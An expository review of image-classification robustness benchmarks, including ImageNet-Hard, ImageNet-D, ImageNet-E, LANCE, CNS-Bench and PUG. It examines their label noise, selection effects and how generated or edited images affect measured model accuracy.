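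The ImageNet-Hard paper sorts EfficientNet-L2's errors on the benchmark by how closely the predicted class is related to the correct one. "Common" errors, which made up 39.4%, confuse related classes, such as a bucket and a barrel. "Rare" errors, which made up 60.6%, confuse unrelated ones, such as a cloak and a jigsaw puzzle. The paper acknowledges that debatable labels may cause some of the common errors, and attributes many of the rare ones to abstract images and unusual poses or forms.

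GPT-3.5 sorted the errors using only the names of the labeled and predicted classes, so its sorting is weak evidence about what is in the pictures. If a photograph showed a jigsaw puzzle but was wrongly labeled "cloak", a correct answer from EfficientNet-L2 would have been counted as a rare error. The same would have happened if the model had named a second object in a crowded scene.

Guo checked the labels against a recent relabelling of ImageNet in which annotators drew a box around every noticeable object. For 32% of the images in the half of ImageNet-Hard drawn from ImageNet, none of the accepted labels matches an object in the picture. In ImageNet's full validation set, 11.1% of labels are wrong. ImageNet-Hard's builders had estimated the remaining label noise at 14.7% from their own inspection.

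Zooming seems to increase the share of wrong labels. Guo took the ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies with the standard crop and tried all 324 crops on them. At least one crop gave the labelled answer for 90% of the correctly labelled photographs but only 78% of the wrongly labelled ones, so a wrongly labelled photograph was 2.2 times as likely to fail with every crop. When Guo reran the builders' CLIP filter on unaltered ImageNet photographs, 56.5% of those it kept had wrong labels. The human checks presumably removed many of these. Including ImageNet-C may have added more, because a photograph of the wrong object is likely to fail in all seven versions.

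The labels in the other half are probably no better, though there is less evidence. One annotator, who did not see any model's answers, labelled 200 of these images and could decide on 143. By the annotator's judgement, 41% had wrong labels, including 34% of the sketches and 66% of the ObjectNet photographs. ObjectNet's photographers knew what they were photographing, so where the annotator judged a label wrong, the object may often just be unrecognisable.

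If 32% of the images have no correct answer, the label ceiling for the ImageNet half is about 68%. A model at 62.5% is further from saturation than that ceiling suggests, because some of its points come from wrong labels. Guo rescored the models, accepting any class that annotators had found in the picture and excluding pictures with no ImageNet class. On the remaining 4,767 images, the best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. It gained credit for 26% of the answers previously marked wrong and lost credit for 13% of those previously marked right, because they matched the label but the object was not in the picture.

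With the corrected answers, the maximum score should be near 100%, so the best model still falls about 35 points short, failing to name anything the annotators found in roughly 1,650 images. Some of those failures may be the annotators' mistakes, since for 14% of ImageNet photographs, this relabelling and ImageNet-ReaL differ on whether the original label is right. Fog, frost and noise must also account for some. But a good part of ImageNet-Hard does seem to be visually difficult. The corrections move no model in the top ten by more than two places in the ranking.

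Comparisons with a baseline are less reliable. Across the full benchmark, the 22 zero-shot models in Guo's study have an effective robustness of −3.7 points with the original labels and +2.1 points with corrected ones. But outside the ImageNet half, two language models made the corrections, and they miss many wrong labels. On the ImageNet half, where people corrected the labels, effective robustness rises from −12.5 to −8.4 points but stays negative, as expected on a set made of CLIP's errors.

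### Difficulty measured by viewing time

Before ImageNet-Hard's release, the students checked labels by accepting or rejecting them, which is easier than naming the objects. Nobody did the naming task, so the original results include no human accuracy to compare with the models' scores. A model-based filter also goes out of date, because CLIP's successors will fail on different images.

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, defined an image's difficulty by how long people need to see it to recognize what it shows. They showed each picture for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds, then covered it with a patterned mask to interrupt further visual processing. The viewer then chose among 50 class names, with no time limit. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which more than half of the viewers chose correctly.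 Only the 10-second duration is long enough for the eyes to move to a second point.

The researchers took 2,500 images from ImageNet and 2,500 from ObjectNet, covering the same 50 kinds of household object, and cropped each one around its target. More than 2,600 online workers took part. Each image had seven viewers at each of the six display times, and nobody saw the same image twice. After the researchers dropped 229 images, mostly for errors in labelling, cropping or the assignment of viewers, they had 200,382 judgements on 4,771 images.

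Home monitors can't reliably display an image for only 17 milliseconds, and some display it for about twice that long, so Mayo and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 12 people and 200 of the images. Accuracy at 17 milliseconds was about half as high as online, which is consistent with home monitors having displayed the images for too long. At 10 seconds, accuracy was close to 100%, about 10 percentage points higher than online, probably because there were fewer distractions.

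Most images in both datasets were easy, because few of the 42 people who viewed each one got it wrong. The researchers estimate that nearly 90% of measured performance comes from images that are easy for people. They suspect the usual way of collecting labels contributes to this, since asking several annotators for a quick consensus tends to exclude images that take effort to recognize.

ImageNet and ObjectNet also had almost the same spread of difficulty for people, even though models do much worse on ObjectNet. Cropping may partly explain this, because it removed the clutter that the zoom study had found to be a large part of ObjectNet's difficulty. The comparison is therefore better evidence about pose and appearance than about whole scenes.

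Images that are hard for people still tend to be hard for models. Most models were much less accurate on images that people needed longer to recognize, although people in the laboratory were nearly perfect on these images when given 10 seconds. A ResNet-50 learned them later in training, reached its final prediction in later layers, and was fooled by smaller adversarial changes. But together these three measures placed images in the correct one of three viewing-time groups only 47.7% of the time, so none of them is a good substitute for testing people.

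When images were sorted by viewing time, larger versions in most model families had a smaller performance gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet on easy images but made little progress on hard ones. CLIP models were the clear exception. Their gap narrowed on both, although the trend appeared to weaken for the largest versions.

Viewing time could help to separate ImageNet-Hard's difficult images from its mislabelled ones. If people miss an object at 17 milliseconds but name it correctly after 10 seconds, the image is hard but the label is right. If they still disagree with the label after 10 seconds, either the label is wrong or the image does not show enough. Mayo and colleagues put the cost of testing a few hundred images at hundreds of dollars. Their 50 classes were familiar objects chosen to look different from one another, but ImageNet-Hard includes dozens of dog breeds and bird and snake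 species, and most people could not name a dowitcher, for example, however long they looked at it.

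## Diffusion-generated images chosen because models fail on them

ImageNet-Hard was limited to existing images, and many of the labels it inherited were wrong. An image generator can make a new picture of a bench in a swimming pool that already has a label, because the prompt contains the word "bench". Zhang and colleagues built ImageNet-D this way and released it in 2024. It consists of 4,835 generated images, covering 113 kinds of object, that four models all misclassified. Part of the appeal was cost, since ObjectNet, the most similar earlier set of photographs, needed 5,982 workers.

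### How a diffusion model makes a picture

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to images and teach a network to predict that noise. To make a new image, a program starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, often 20 to 50 times, removing some of the predicted noise each time until a picture remains. A second network turns the prompt into vectors, which the first network uses at every step to steer the picture towards the prompt. Stable Diffusion, the model behind ImageNet-D, works on a compressed version of the image and converts the result to pixels at the end. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write the process as x = G(z; e) in *SD-NAE*, a paper on generating images that fool classifiers, where z is the starting noise and e is the encoded prompt. The same prompt with different noise gives a different picture, and no step checks that the requested object appears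 in it.

### How the builders made and chose the images

Zhang and colleagues started with the 113 classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet. They took lists of backgrounds, textures and materials from Broden, an older collection of annotated images, and paired every class with every item, for 61,811 combinations. Each prompt changes one property of the object or its surroundings. The table also gives the accuracy of a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, on all the generated images before selection.

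| Property | Options | Example prompt | CLIP accuracy on the pool (%) | Images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 468 | "A backpack in the wheat field" | 95.8 | 3,764 |
| Texture | 47 | "A knitted backpack" | 94.0 | 498 |
| Material | 32 | "A backpack made of leather" | 93.8 | 573 |

They then ran four surrogate models on the pool: two versions of CLIP ViT-L/14 with different input resolutions, a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, and an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They kept an image only if all four models misclassified it, which Zhang and colleagues call a shared failure. Since CLIP ViT-L/14 had to misclassify every kept image, those images can make up at most about 4.5% of the pool, so the pool must have held at least 107,000 images.

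Graduate students checked the shared failures first. Zhang and colleagues then had online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk evaluate the labels. They told the workers which object to look for and asked whether they could recognise it in the image and whether the thing shown could be used as that object. An image could qualify with a yes to either question, because an object made of a strange material may still be usable without looking typical. Each batch of up to 20 images included an obvious example of the object, a picture of something else, and two pictures that appeared twice. Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who failed one of these tests.

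Backgrounds account for 78% of the benchmark's images, some classes have far more images than others, and many combinations of object and property have none. The selection also discarded the easy images, which could have helped explain the failures. If models fail on a backpack in a wheat field, the cause may be the wheat or something peculiar to that image. Comparing it with other images from the same prompt, or with images of the same backpack elsewhere, would help show which.

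### The scores and the 60% drop

Zhang and colleagues tested 25 models. The table shows some of their results as top-1 accuracy in per cent, with the drop from ImageNet in percentage points. The last five models are multimodal language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 62.8 | 10.3 | 52.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 67.7 | 12.6 | 55.0 |
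| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet | 72.1 | 12.0 | 60.1 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.5 | 22.0 | 40.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 21.9 | 46.1 |
| LLaVA | 79.3 | 49.7 | 29.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.1 | 72.0 | 17.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 72.0 | 16.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 13B | 86.8 | 72.9 | 13.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34B | 85.8 | 64.8 | 21.1 |

The paper's abstract mentions CLIP and MiniGPT-4 and then gives a reduction of "up to 60%". That figure is the percentage-point drop from ImageNet accuracy for ViT-B/16, an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet. The largest drop among CLIP models is 46 points, and among multimodal language models it is 30.

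The ordinary classifiers score about 10 points lower than usual on the ImageNet baseline. ResNet-101, for example, scores 67.7% instead of its usual score of about 77%. Zhang and colleagues may have used only the ImageNet photographs from the 113 shared classes, but they do not explain the difference.

A bigger problem is that the drop from ImageNet includes the effect of selection, and for CLIP ViT-L/14 selection accounts for the whole drop. That model may have scored high on the unselected pool partly because Stable Diffusion 2.1 reads prompts with a CLIP-style text network, so its pictures may suit CLIP especially well. Zhang and colleagues don't report pool accuracy for the other models, so readers can't tell how much selection lowered their scores. ResNet-101, for example, scored 12.6% on the selected images but might have scored 90% or 50% on the pool.

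The drops for multimodal language models can't be compared with the others, because these models only had to choose between the correct class and the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 had rated highest. LLaVA did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Kisel found in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) that weak wrong options can inflate scores in tests like this, but here a strong model had already chosen the wrong option over the correct class.

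LLaVA scored below chance on textures (40.5%) and materials (36.3%). A likely explanation is that its image network, CLIP ViT-L/14, also supplied the wrong answers. But LLaVA-1.5, which uses a higher-resolution version of that network, scored 72%, while CLIP ViT-L/14 would score zero on the same two options because it ranked the wrong one higher every time. So CLIP's image features seem to contain at least some of the information needed to recognise these objects, even when CLIP matches the image to the wrong text.

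The 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT does worse than the older LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet-D, despite beating it on other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that ImageNet-D tests something different. However, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT, listed only in their supplement, does slightly better than LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet-D.

The newest scores on ImageNet-D appear to come from a software tutorial, *AIMv2 Outperforms CLIP on Synthetic Dataset ImageNet-D* (Sahota, 2025). The zero-shot version of AIMv2, an Apple model that learned by predicting pieces of images and then text, scored 41.9%. CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 25.1% in the same test, compared with 21.6% in the original paper. Sahota had the models choose among ImageNet-D's own class names, which may account for some of the difference between the two CLIP scores. AIMv2's score is well above that of any CLIP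 model in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but there seem to be no published results for the strongest models of 2026.

### Whether the failures carry over to other models

To test whether the images also cause errors in models not used to select them, Zhang and colleagues built versions of the background set with one to eight surrogates and measured the accuracy of three other models: CLIP ViT-B/16, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. Accuracy fell as they added surrogates, but more slowly after four, the number they chose. Textures and materials showed the same trend.

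The failures do transfer, but the three models are a narrow test because they are all related to the surrogates. CLIP ViT-B/16 is a smaller relative of two of the surrogates, LLaVA contains one of them, and MiniGPT-4 uses another CLIP-style image network. The ordinary classifiers in the main results are less closely related, and all of them score below 15%. But they are also weaker models, and without their pool accuracy it is hard to tell how much of their low scores is due to transfer.

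Zhang and colleagues then applied the surrogate rule to ImageNet's own photographs and compared the results with ImageNet-D.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | ImageNet photographs the surrogates got wrong | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 11.1 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA | 79.3 | 41.4 | 49.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 65.2 | 72.0 |

They conclude that synthetic failures transfer about as well as natural ones. The table also shows that using natural images instead of generated ones could have produced even lower scores.

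Wrong labels probably explain part of the difference between the two sets. Guo applied ImageNet-D's four-model rule to ImageNet's validation photographs. The rule kept 10.8% of them, and 41.4% of those had wrong labels. If the photographs in Zhang and colleagues' comparison were similar, and CLIP ViT-B/16 scored zero on the mislabelled ones, its score on the rest would be about 19%, close to its 21.9% on ImageNet-D. This calculation is rough because the two groups may have used different subsets of ImageNet, but it suggests that generated and real images are about equally hard when selected by the same rule.

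### What different training changes

Four training methods that make a ResNet-50 more resistant to the noise and blur in ImageNet-C did not improve its accuracy on ImageNet-D. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 10.2%, and the four modified ones scored between 8.8% and 10.1%. Zhang and colleagues infer that ImageNet-C does not capture the robustness their benchmark measures. That may be right, but a ResNet-50 was also one of the surrogates used to select the images, so the selection itself lowers this architecture's scores. The surrogate got every image wrong, so the ResNet-50 that scored 10.2% was presumably a separately trained copy. In that case, about a tenth of the surrogate's failures were specific to its training run.

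Pretraining ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, on the larger, 22,000-category ImageNet improved its results on all three parts of the benchmark, especially on backgrounds. Replacing an older vision transformer with a newer architecture improved results only on backgrounds.

The largest gain came from training on generated images. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of ResNet-18, a small pretrained network, on ImageNet plus 111,098 extra images. The extra images were either more ImageNet photographs or generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly, with the same number per class.

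| Extra training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.8 | 24.8 | 10.4 |
| Generated images | 56.6 | 26.1 | 27.9 |

Training on generated images raised accuracy by 19 points on ImageNet-D. On ObjectNet's photographs it raised accuracy by 4.6 points, only 1.3 more than training on extra photographs did. Most of the gain did not carry over to photographs, so the network seems to have learned a good deal about how Stable Diffusion draws these 113 objects. That is a reason to suspect that ImageNet-D partly tests familiarity with Stable Diffusion's images. Zhang and colleagues read the ObjectNet result as evidence of better generalisation, and *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) also found that a mixture of real and synthetic images works best for robustness.

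### Does the benchmark test the models or the generator?

A classifier can fail on a generated image because the generator made a mistake. If the prompt asks for a spatula, the image may contain no spatula, a malformed one, or something halfway between a spatula and a ladle. Even an image of a well-formed object may contain artefacts, small traces of the generation process that photographs lack.

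As with ImageNet-Hard, filtering concentrates these mistakes. Guo gives a formula for the share of wrong labels among the images that survive:

θ = π · c / f

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the pool, c is the share of wrongly labelled images that survive, and f is the share of all images that survive. For ImageNet-D's backgrounds, f is at most 4.2%, because CLIP ViT-L/14 classified 95.8% of the images correctly. If 1% of the generated images lacked the requested object and the surrogates never gave the requested label for them, at least 0.01 / 0.042, or 24%, of the survivors would have wrong labels before any human check.

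Generators do make such mistakes. Lin and colleagues found that 8 of 100 pictures of broccoli from Stable Diffusion looked unnatural, although they used a reduced version of the model that makes very small images. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Texturing Synthetic Data* (2024) used diffusion models to add surface detail to rendered objects for training. The results were no better than with random textures. The paper suggests this may be because the diffusion model slightly changed shapes such as mug handles, which made the labels inaccurate, and left strong artefacts such as blurred backgrounds.

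Zhang and colleagues defend their benchmark mainly with a human check. The 679 workers who passed the hidden tests completed 1,540 batches, and agreement on a sample of the images was 91.09%. If this means that workers accepted the label about 91% of the time, bad labels cannot explain why CLIP models score around 22%. The check removes most of the worry that objects are missing from the images.

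The human check does less to remove ambiguous images. The workers knew the intended answer, and someone told to look for a ladle may well see one in a picture they would otherwise have called a mixing bowl. The question about use makes this more likely, since one object can often serve as another. CLIP calls one ImageNet-D image labeled "ladle" a mixing bowl and another labeled "spatula" a measuring cup. Workers could have accepted these answers too, but they were not asked about them. Zhang and colleagues also do not report how many shared failures the students and workers rejected, so readers cannot tell how often the generator was at fault.

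The best reply to the concern about artefacts is that CLIP ViT-L/14 scored highly on the pool. Every image in it came from the same generator, so generation alone does not stop that model from recognising objects. Models can pick up traces of generation, though. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) froze several foundation vision models and trained a linear layer on their features to tell real images from ones made by an early Stable Diffusion model. The detector also worked on images from diffusion models it had never seen, including some released years later. Such traces could therefore be among the reasons why four models failed on the few images in ImageNet-D but not on most of the pool, although the result does not show that they change which object a model recognises.

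Some failures look like ordinary confusion about backgrounds. CLIP labelled a bench in a swimming pool as swimming trunks, and a plunger on a badminton court as a tennis racket. When Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to find the ImageNet photographs most similar to ImageNet-D images, the results often had a matching background or showed an object that usually appears in such a place, a pattern that malformed objects would be less likely to produce.

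The ImageNet photographs show different scenes, so comparing them with the generated images does not establish whether models fail because the scenes are unusual or because the images are generated. A direct test would be to photograph real benches in pools and plungers on badminton courts, and check whether the models that fail on the generated versions also fail on the photographs. It would be easier to run the same prompts through a second generator and see whether the same combinations remain difficult. People should also name the objects without a hint, choosing from the same list of classes as the models. Zhang and colleagues ran none of these tests, so their results support a claim about Stable Diffusion's images more firmly than one about unusual scenes in general.

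### Searching the generator for failures

Zhang and colleagues generated images first and looked for failures afterwards. Lin and colleagues instead steer the generator towards a failure. Their method, SD-NAE, begins with a prompt such as "A high-quality image of a cat" and changes the vector that stands for the word "cat". At each step, the program generates an image, shows it to a classifier, and works backwards through both networks to find the small change to the vector that would most mislead the classifier. In symbols, it looks for the vector v that minimises

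L(F(G(z; e(v))), y) + λ · R(v, v₀)

where F is the classifier, y is the wrong answer it should give, L is small when it gives that answer, and v₀ is the original vector for "cat". R grows as v moves away from v₀, and the weight λ sets how strongly to penalise this, so that the picture still shows a cat.

Lin and colleagues tried this on a ResNet-50 with ten classes, including broccoli, gorilla and jellyfish. They chose classes that the model recognised in at least 90% of generated pictures, and started only from pictures it classified correctly. Of 200 attempts, 43.5% produced, within 20 steps, at least one image that the model misclassified but the researchers still recognised as the right object. Changing the encoding of the whole prompt succeeded in 20% of attempts, and changing the starting noise in 10%. Each image took about a minute.

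The search produced these failures from pictures the classifier had recognised, so its success rate is weak evidence of how often a ResNet-50 would fail on pictures from ordinary prompts. The altered vector may not correspond to any word a person could type. Lin and colleagues judged the images themselves and did not test them on other classifiers. The generator problem is also harder to avoid, because distorting the object is an easy way to mislead a classifier. *VENOM* (2025) describes a trade-off between success rate and image quality in earlier diffusion-based methods. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) reports a misclassification rate of 79%.

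More recent searches have targeted multimodal language models. *DASH* (2025) adjusts a diffusion model's input until one of these models reports an object that is not in the picture, and uses a separate object detector to keep the search from simply drawing the object. *GHOST* (2025) looks for the same kind of error, starting from real photographs. It also tests whether its generated images mislead other models, and reports that people rated them about as natural as ordinary diffusion output.

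These methods generate new failure cases as needed, but they have not led to a standard image set. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark built specifically for adversarial inputs made with diffusion models. The most similar newer dataset to ImageNet-D is a set of 36,000 images that Huang, Ojha and colleagues made with DALL-E 3 in *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025). But they set the difficulty in the prompt and kept both easy and hard images.

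## Edited and rendered images that change one property at a time

ImageNet-D shows each object in only one setting. A counterfactual image pair allows a comparison by showing the same object in two pictures that differ in one property, such as the background or the object's size. The unaltered picture is the control. If a model recognises a backpack in a bedroom but not in a wheat field, and nothing else has changed, the new scene caused the error.

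The average effect of an edit is measured by the matched drop, which is the model's accuracy on the original images minus its accuracy on the edited versions. A wrong label or an odd-looking object usually affects both images in a pair, so its effect cancels out. Such problems do not cancel out in ImageNet-D, because its images were selected for making models fail, whatever the reason.

A change in accuracy can be attributed to the edited property only if the edit changes nothing else and the label still fits the image. The editing software can also damage images itself, and researchers can measure this damage by running images through the software without requesting any change.

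### ImageNet-E: new backgrounds, sizes and positions

*ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) contains eleven versions of each of 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals, or 47,872 images in 373 classes. Each photograph came with a mask showing which pixels belong to the animal.

To change an animal's size, position or direction, their program first cuts it out and fills the hole with plausible background. It then resizes, moves or rotates the cut-out and uses a diffusion model to blend it back in. At every denoising step, the program inserts the animal into the background with a matching amount of noise:

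x = M ⊙ x_object + (1 − M) ⊙ x_background

Here M is the mask, which is 1 for the animal's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. To change the background, the diffusion model redraws everything outside the mask, steered towards simpler or busier textures. Li and colleagues measure busyness by summing the strengths of all the spatial frequencies in the image.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four models lose on most of the versions. EfficientNet-L2 did best in the original ImageNet-Hard tests.

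| Edit | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-L2 | CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (noise added and removed) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Simpler background | 7.3 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 11.0 |
| Busier background | 13.4 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 14.5 |
| Background from another photograph | 13.3 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 18.4 |
| Background steered to mislead a classifier | 29.9 | 16.5 | 12.7 | 33.7 |
| Animal shrunk to 10% of the picture | 7.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 11.7 |
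| Animal shrunk to 5% | 21.3 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 23.7 |
| Animal shrunk to 5% and moved | 26.5 | 12.4 | 6.0 | 27.2 |
| Animal rotated | 25.1 | 13.0 | 4.6 | 18.1 |
| *Accuracy on the originals (%)* | 92.7 | 96.4 | 97.6 | 87.6 |

The paper's headline figure, an average drop of 9.23 points on busier backgrounds, covers only the seven smaller models in its main comparison. The seven larger ones lose 7.8 points on average.

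Some of the edits measure less than their names suggest. Li and colleagues moved only animals that they had already shrunk to 5% of the picture, because large ones have little room to move, so most of the "position" drop comes from shrinking. For ResNet-50, the move itself adds about 5 points. Another edit steers the background to mislead a classifier. Like SD-NAE, this is a search for failures, so it doesn't show how much backgrounds matter in general. It is still one of the ten edits in each model's overall average, and leaving it out lowers ResNet-50's average drop from 15.7 to 14.1 points.

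Li and colleagues call the loss from the editing process negligible, and it is about 2 points or less for the networks in their main comparison that they trained or tested with ImageNet's labels. Zero-shot CLIP models lose between 3 and 6 points from editing alone. On busier backgrounds, CLIP ViT-L/14 loses more than ResNet-50 before this editing loss is subtracted, but less afterward (10.1 points versus 11.4). On backgrounds from other photographs, CLIP still loses more after the same subtraction.

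To test whether the diagnosis was useful, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures with swapped backgrounds. Its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.0% on ImageNet, from 6.5% to 9.4% on ImageNet-A, and from 83.7% to 85.0% on ImageNet-E. The gain on the edited images in ImageNet-E was no larger than the gain on the ordinary ones in ImageNet, so this is weak evidence that the training fixed a specific problem with backgrounds.

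### LANCE: edits written by a language model

Li and colleagues chose their edits in advance. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, used a language model to propose them, in the hope of finding weaknesses that nobody had thought to test. Their method has four steps:

1. A captioning model describes a photograph.
2. A language model rewrites one part of the caption: the subject, the object, an adjective, the background or the type of image, such as photo or painting.
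3. Stable Diffusion redraws the photograph to match the new caption while keeping as much of the original as possible.
4. Automatic checks discard captions that alter the labelled object and pictures that do not reflect the new caption.

They applied this to 15 ImageNet classes for which models are known to rely on context, including dog sled, howler monkey and seat belt, and obtained 781 edited pictures. Top-1 accuracy fell by 5.8 points for ResNet-50, 6.4 for a vision transformer, 4.2 for ConvNeXt and 8.0 for CLIP. When they redrew the photographs without changing the caption, no model lost more than 0.4 points, so the redrawing itself seems to lower accuracy very little.

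Wrong labels are a more serious worry, because an edit can remove the labelled object. One edit replaced a typewriter with a stapler in a picture labelled "space bar". Fifteen people rated 50 of the edited pictures and found the original label still plausible for 95%. Fifty pictures give only a rough estimate, but if 5% of the edited pictures no longer show the labelled object, ResNet-50 could lose about 4 points for that reason alone, which is most of its drop in accuracy.

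Prabhu and colleagues also calculate the drops by subtracting the average accuracy on all the originals from the average on all the edits, rather than comparing each edit with its own original. Some classes have many more edits than others. Swimming caps, for example, have many edits and are among the hardest classes, which would lower the average for the edits even if no edit had any effect.

Other edits change more than the intended property. In a picture labelled "miniskirt", an edit meant to make a woman middle-aged also changed her clothes. A model's error on that picture could be due to her age, her new clothes or the loss of the miniskirt.

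LANCE is more useful for generating hypotheses. In one example, ResNet-50 correctly labels a photograph of huskies pulling a sled as "dog sled", but mislabels it after LANCE changes the huskies to schnauzers. Few people would have thought to test dog breed. A single picture does not establish a general weakness, but researchers could follow it up with photographs of real sleds.

### CNS-Bench: shifts of graded strength

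*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses generated pictures in which a shift, meaning a change in style or weather, gets stronger in steps. This can show how strong a shift is when a model starts to fail, which a benchmark with only one snowy version of each picture cannot. The pictures cover 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts, of which eight are styles, such as cartoon, tattoo and plush toy, and six are weather conditions, such as snow, fog and sandstorm.

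The strength comes from an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a diffusion model's own:

θ* = θ + s · θ_adapter

Here θ stands for the original weights and s for the strength. Dünkel and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each class and shift, 1,400 in all. The adapter for a pelican in snow, for example, learns the difference between the model's images for "pelican" and for "pelican in heavy snow". With s at 0 the model generates an ordinary pelican, and a higher s adds more snow. The benchmark uses six values of s, from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. Every image in a series starts from the same noise, and the adapter stays off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, when the layout takes shape. The pelican should therefore stay in roughly the same place throughout the series.

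The value of s only roughly measures how much a picture changes. When Dünkel and colleagues checked with CLIP, raising s by 0.5 made a picture match the description of the shift better 73% of the time. There is also no reason to think that 2.0 on the snow scale is as severe as 2.0 on the tattoo scale.

When the shift is strong, the object can disappear or turn into something else. To remove such pictures, Dünkel and colleagues combined four similarity tests. Two use CLIP to compare the picture with either the class name alone or the class name and the shift. The other two compare the picture with its unshifted version, one using image features from CLIP and the other using features from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. The filter discards any picture that fails at least two tests.

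On pictures that people had labelled, the filter caught 88% of those that no longer showed their class and wrongly discarded 12% of the good ones. An earlier type of filter, which only compares the picture with the class name, caught 90% but wrongly discarded 36%. The final benchmark contains 192,168 of the 420,000 generated pictures, with equal numbers at each strength. People checked 300 of them and judged that 1% did not show the class.

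The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over all 14 shifts. The last row shows how often people could clearly identify the shift.

| | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet | 87 | 86 | 82 | 77 | 69 |
| ResNet-50 | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 | 72 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87 | 87 | 86 | 85 | 82 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 92 | 92 | 91 | 89 | 86 |
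| *Shift clearly visible* | – | 24 | 49 | 76 | 84 |

Model rankings change with the strength of the shift. CLIP is 4 points behind ResNet-50 on unshifted images and 10 points ahead on the most strongly shifted ones. Among models trained only on ImageNet, the plain vision transformer loses the least accuracy when the painting style is weak and the most when it is strong. For the cartoon style, the order stays the same at every strength.

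Dünkel and colleagues also record each picture's failure point, the lowest strength at which a model misclassifies it. Failures build up gradually with snow, but with the cartoon style many occur around a strength of 1.5. The researchers suggest that classifiers may switch to "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. If so, some of these errors come from ambiguous labels, since a cartoon of a pelican could reasonably be labeled "pelican" or "comic book".

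CLIP's and DINOv2's small losses call for some caution because both models were used to filter the images. The benchmark kept an image only if CLIP and DINOv2 rated it similar enough to the class or to the original. This selection effect is the reverse of ImageNet-D's, and it probably makes these two models look more robust than they are, especially at high strengths. ResNet-50's drop on the filtered images was close to its drop on images that people had checked, but ResNet-50 was not part of the filter, so this result can't rule out a bias in favor of CLIP and DINOv2.

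The adapters also learn whatever the diffusion model associates with a shift. If the model's training photographs of pelicans in snow tended to be darker or taken from further away, the adapter may darken the picture or shrink the pelican as well as adding snow. Dünkel and colleagues accept that they cannot always attribute a failure to the named shift alone.

### PUG: exact control in a game engine

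Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *PUG* by rendering images with the Unreal Engine, software for making video games. They placed 3D models of objects in virtual scenes and used a script to set the camera angle, pose, size, surface texture, lighting and background. The engine draws exactly what the script specifies, so an elephant can be moved from a road to a museum without changing the elephant.

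One of their datasets, PUG: Animals, contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles, for a total of 215,040 images. A ResNet-50 that they trained on images with 50 of the backgrounds correctly classified more than 99% of its training images but only 80% of images with the other 14 backgrounds. The animals were the same in both sets, so the new backgrounds must have caused the difference.

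PUG: ImageNet is a test set for existing classifiers, with 88,328 images of 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes. It varies one factor at a time and keeps the others at their default values. The background is usually a bare salt flat. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent.

| Model | ImageNet | Turned around | Tipped sideways | Size | Texture | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
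| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.0 | 22.9 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.9 | 34.2 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 47.5 | 28.5 | 43.1 | 35.0 | 30.9 | 6.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 51.8 | 26.4 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 33.0 | 4.3 |

These figures are accuracies on the altered images. The main results do not include accuracy on the same objects with every factor at its default, so the effect of each factor is unknown. ResNet-50 scores 81.5% on ImageNet and 29.5% when the background changes. It also scores only 38.0% when an object turns around on the salt flat, so much of the drop from ImageNet probably has nothing to do with backgrounds. The objects may not look enough like photographs, and Bordes and colleagues acknowledge that the objects vary a lot in quality and that something may block the view in some images.

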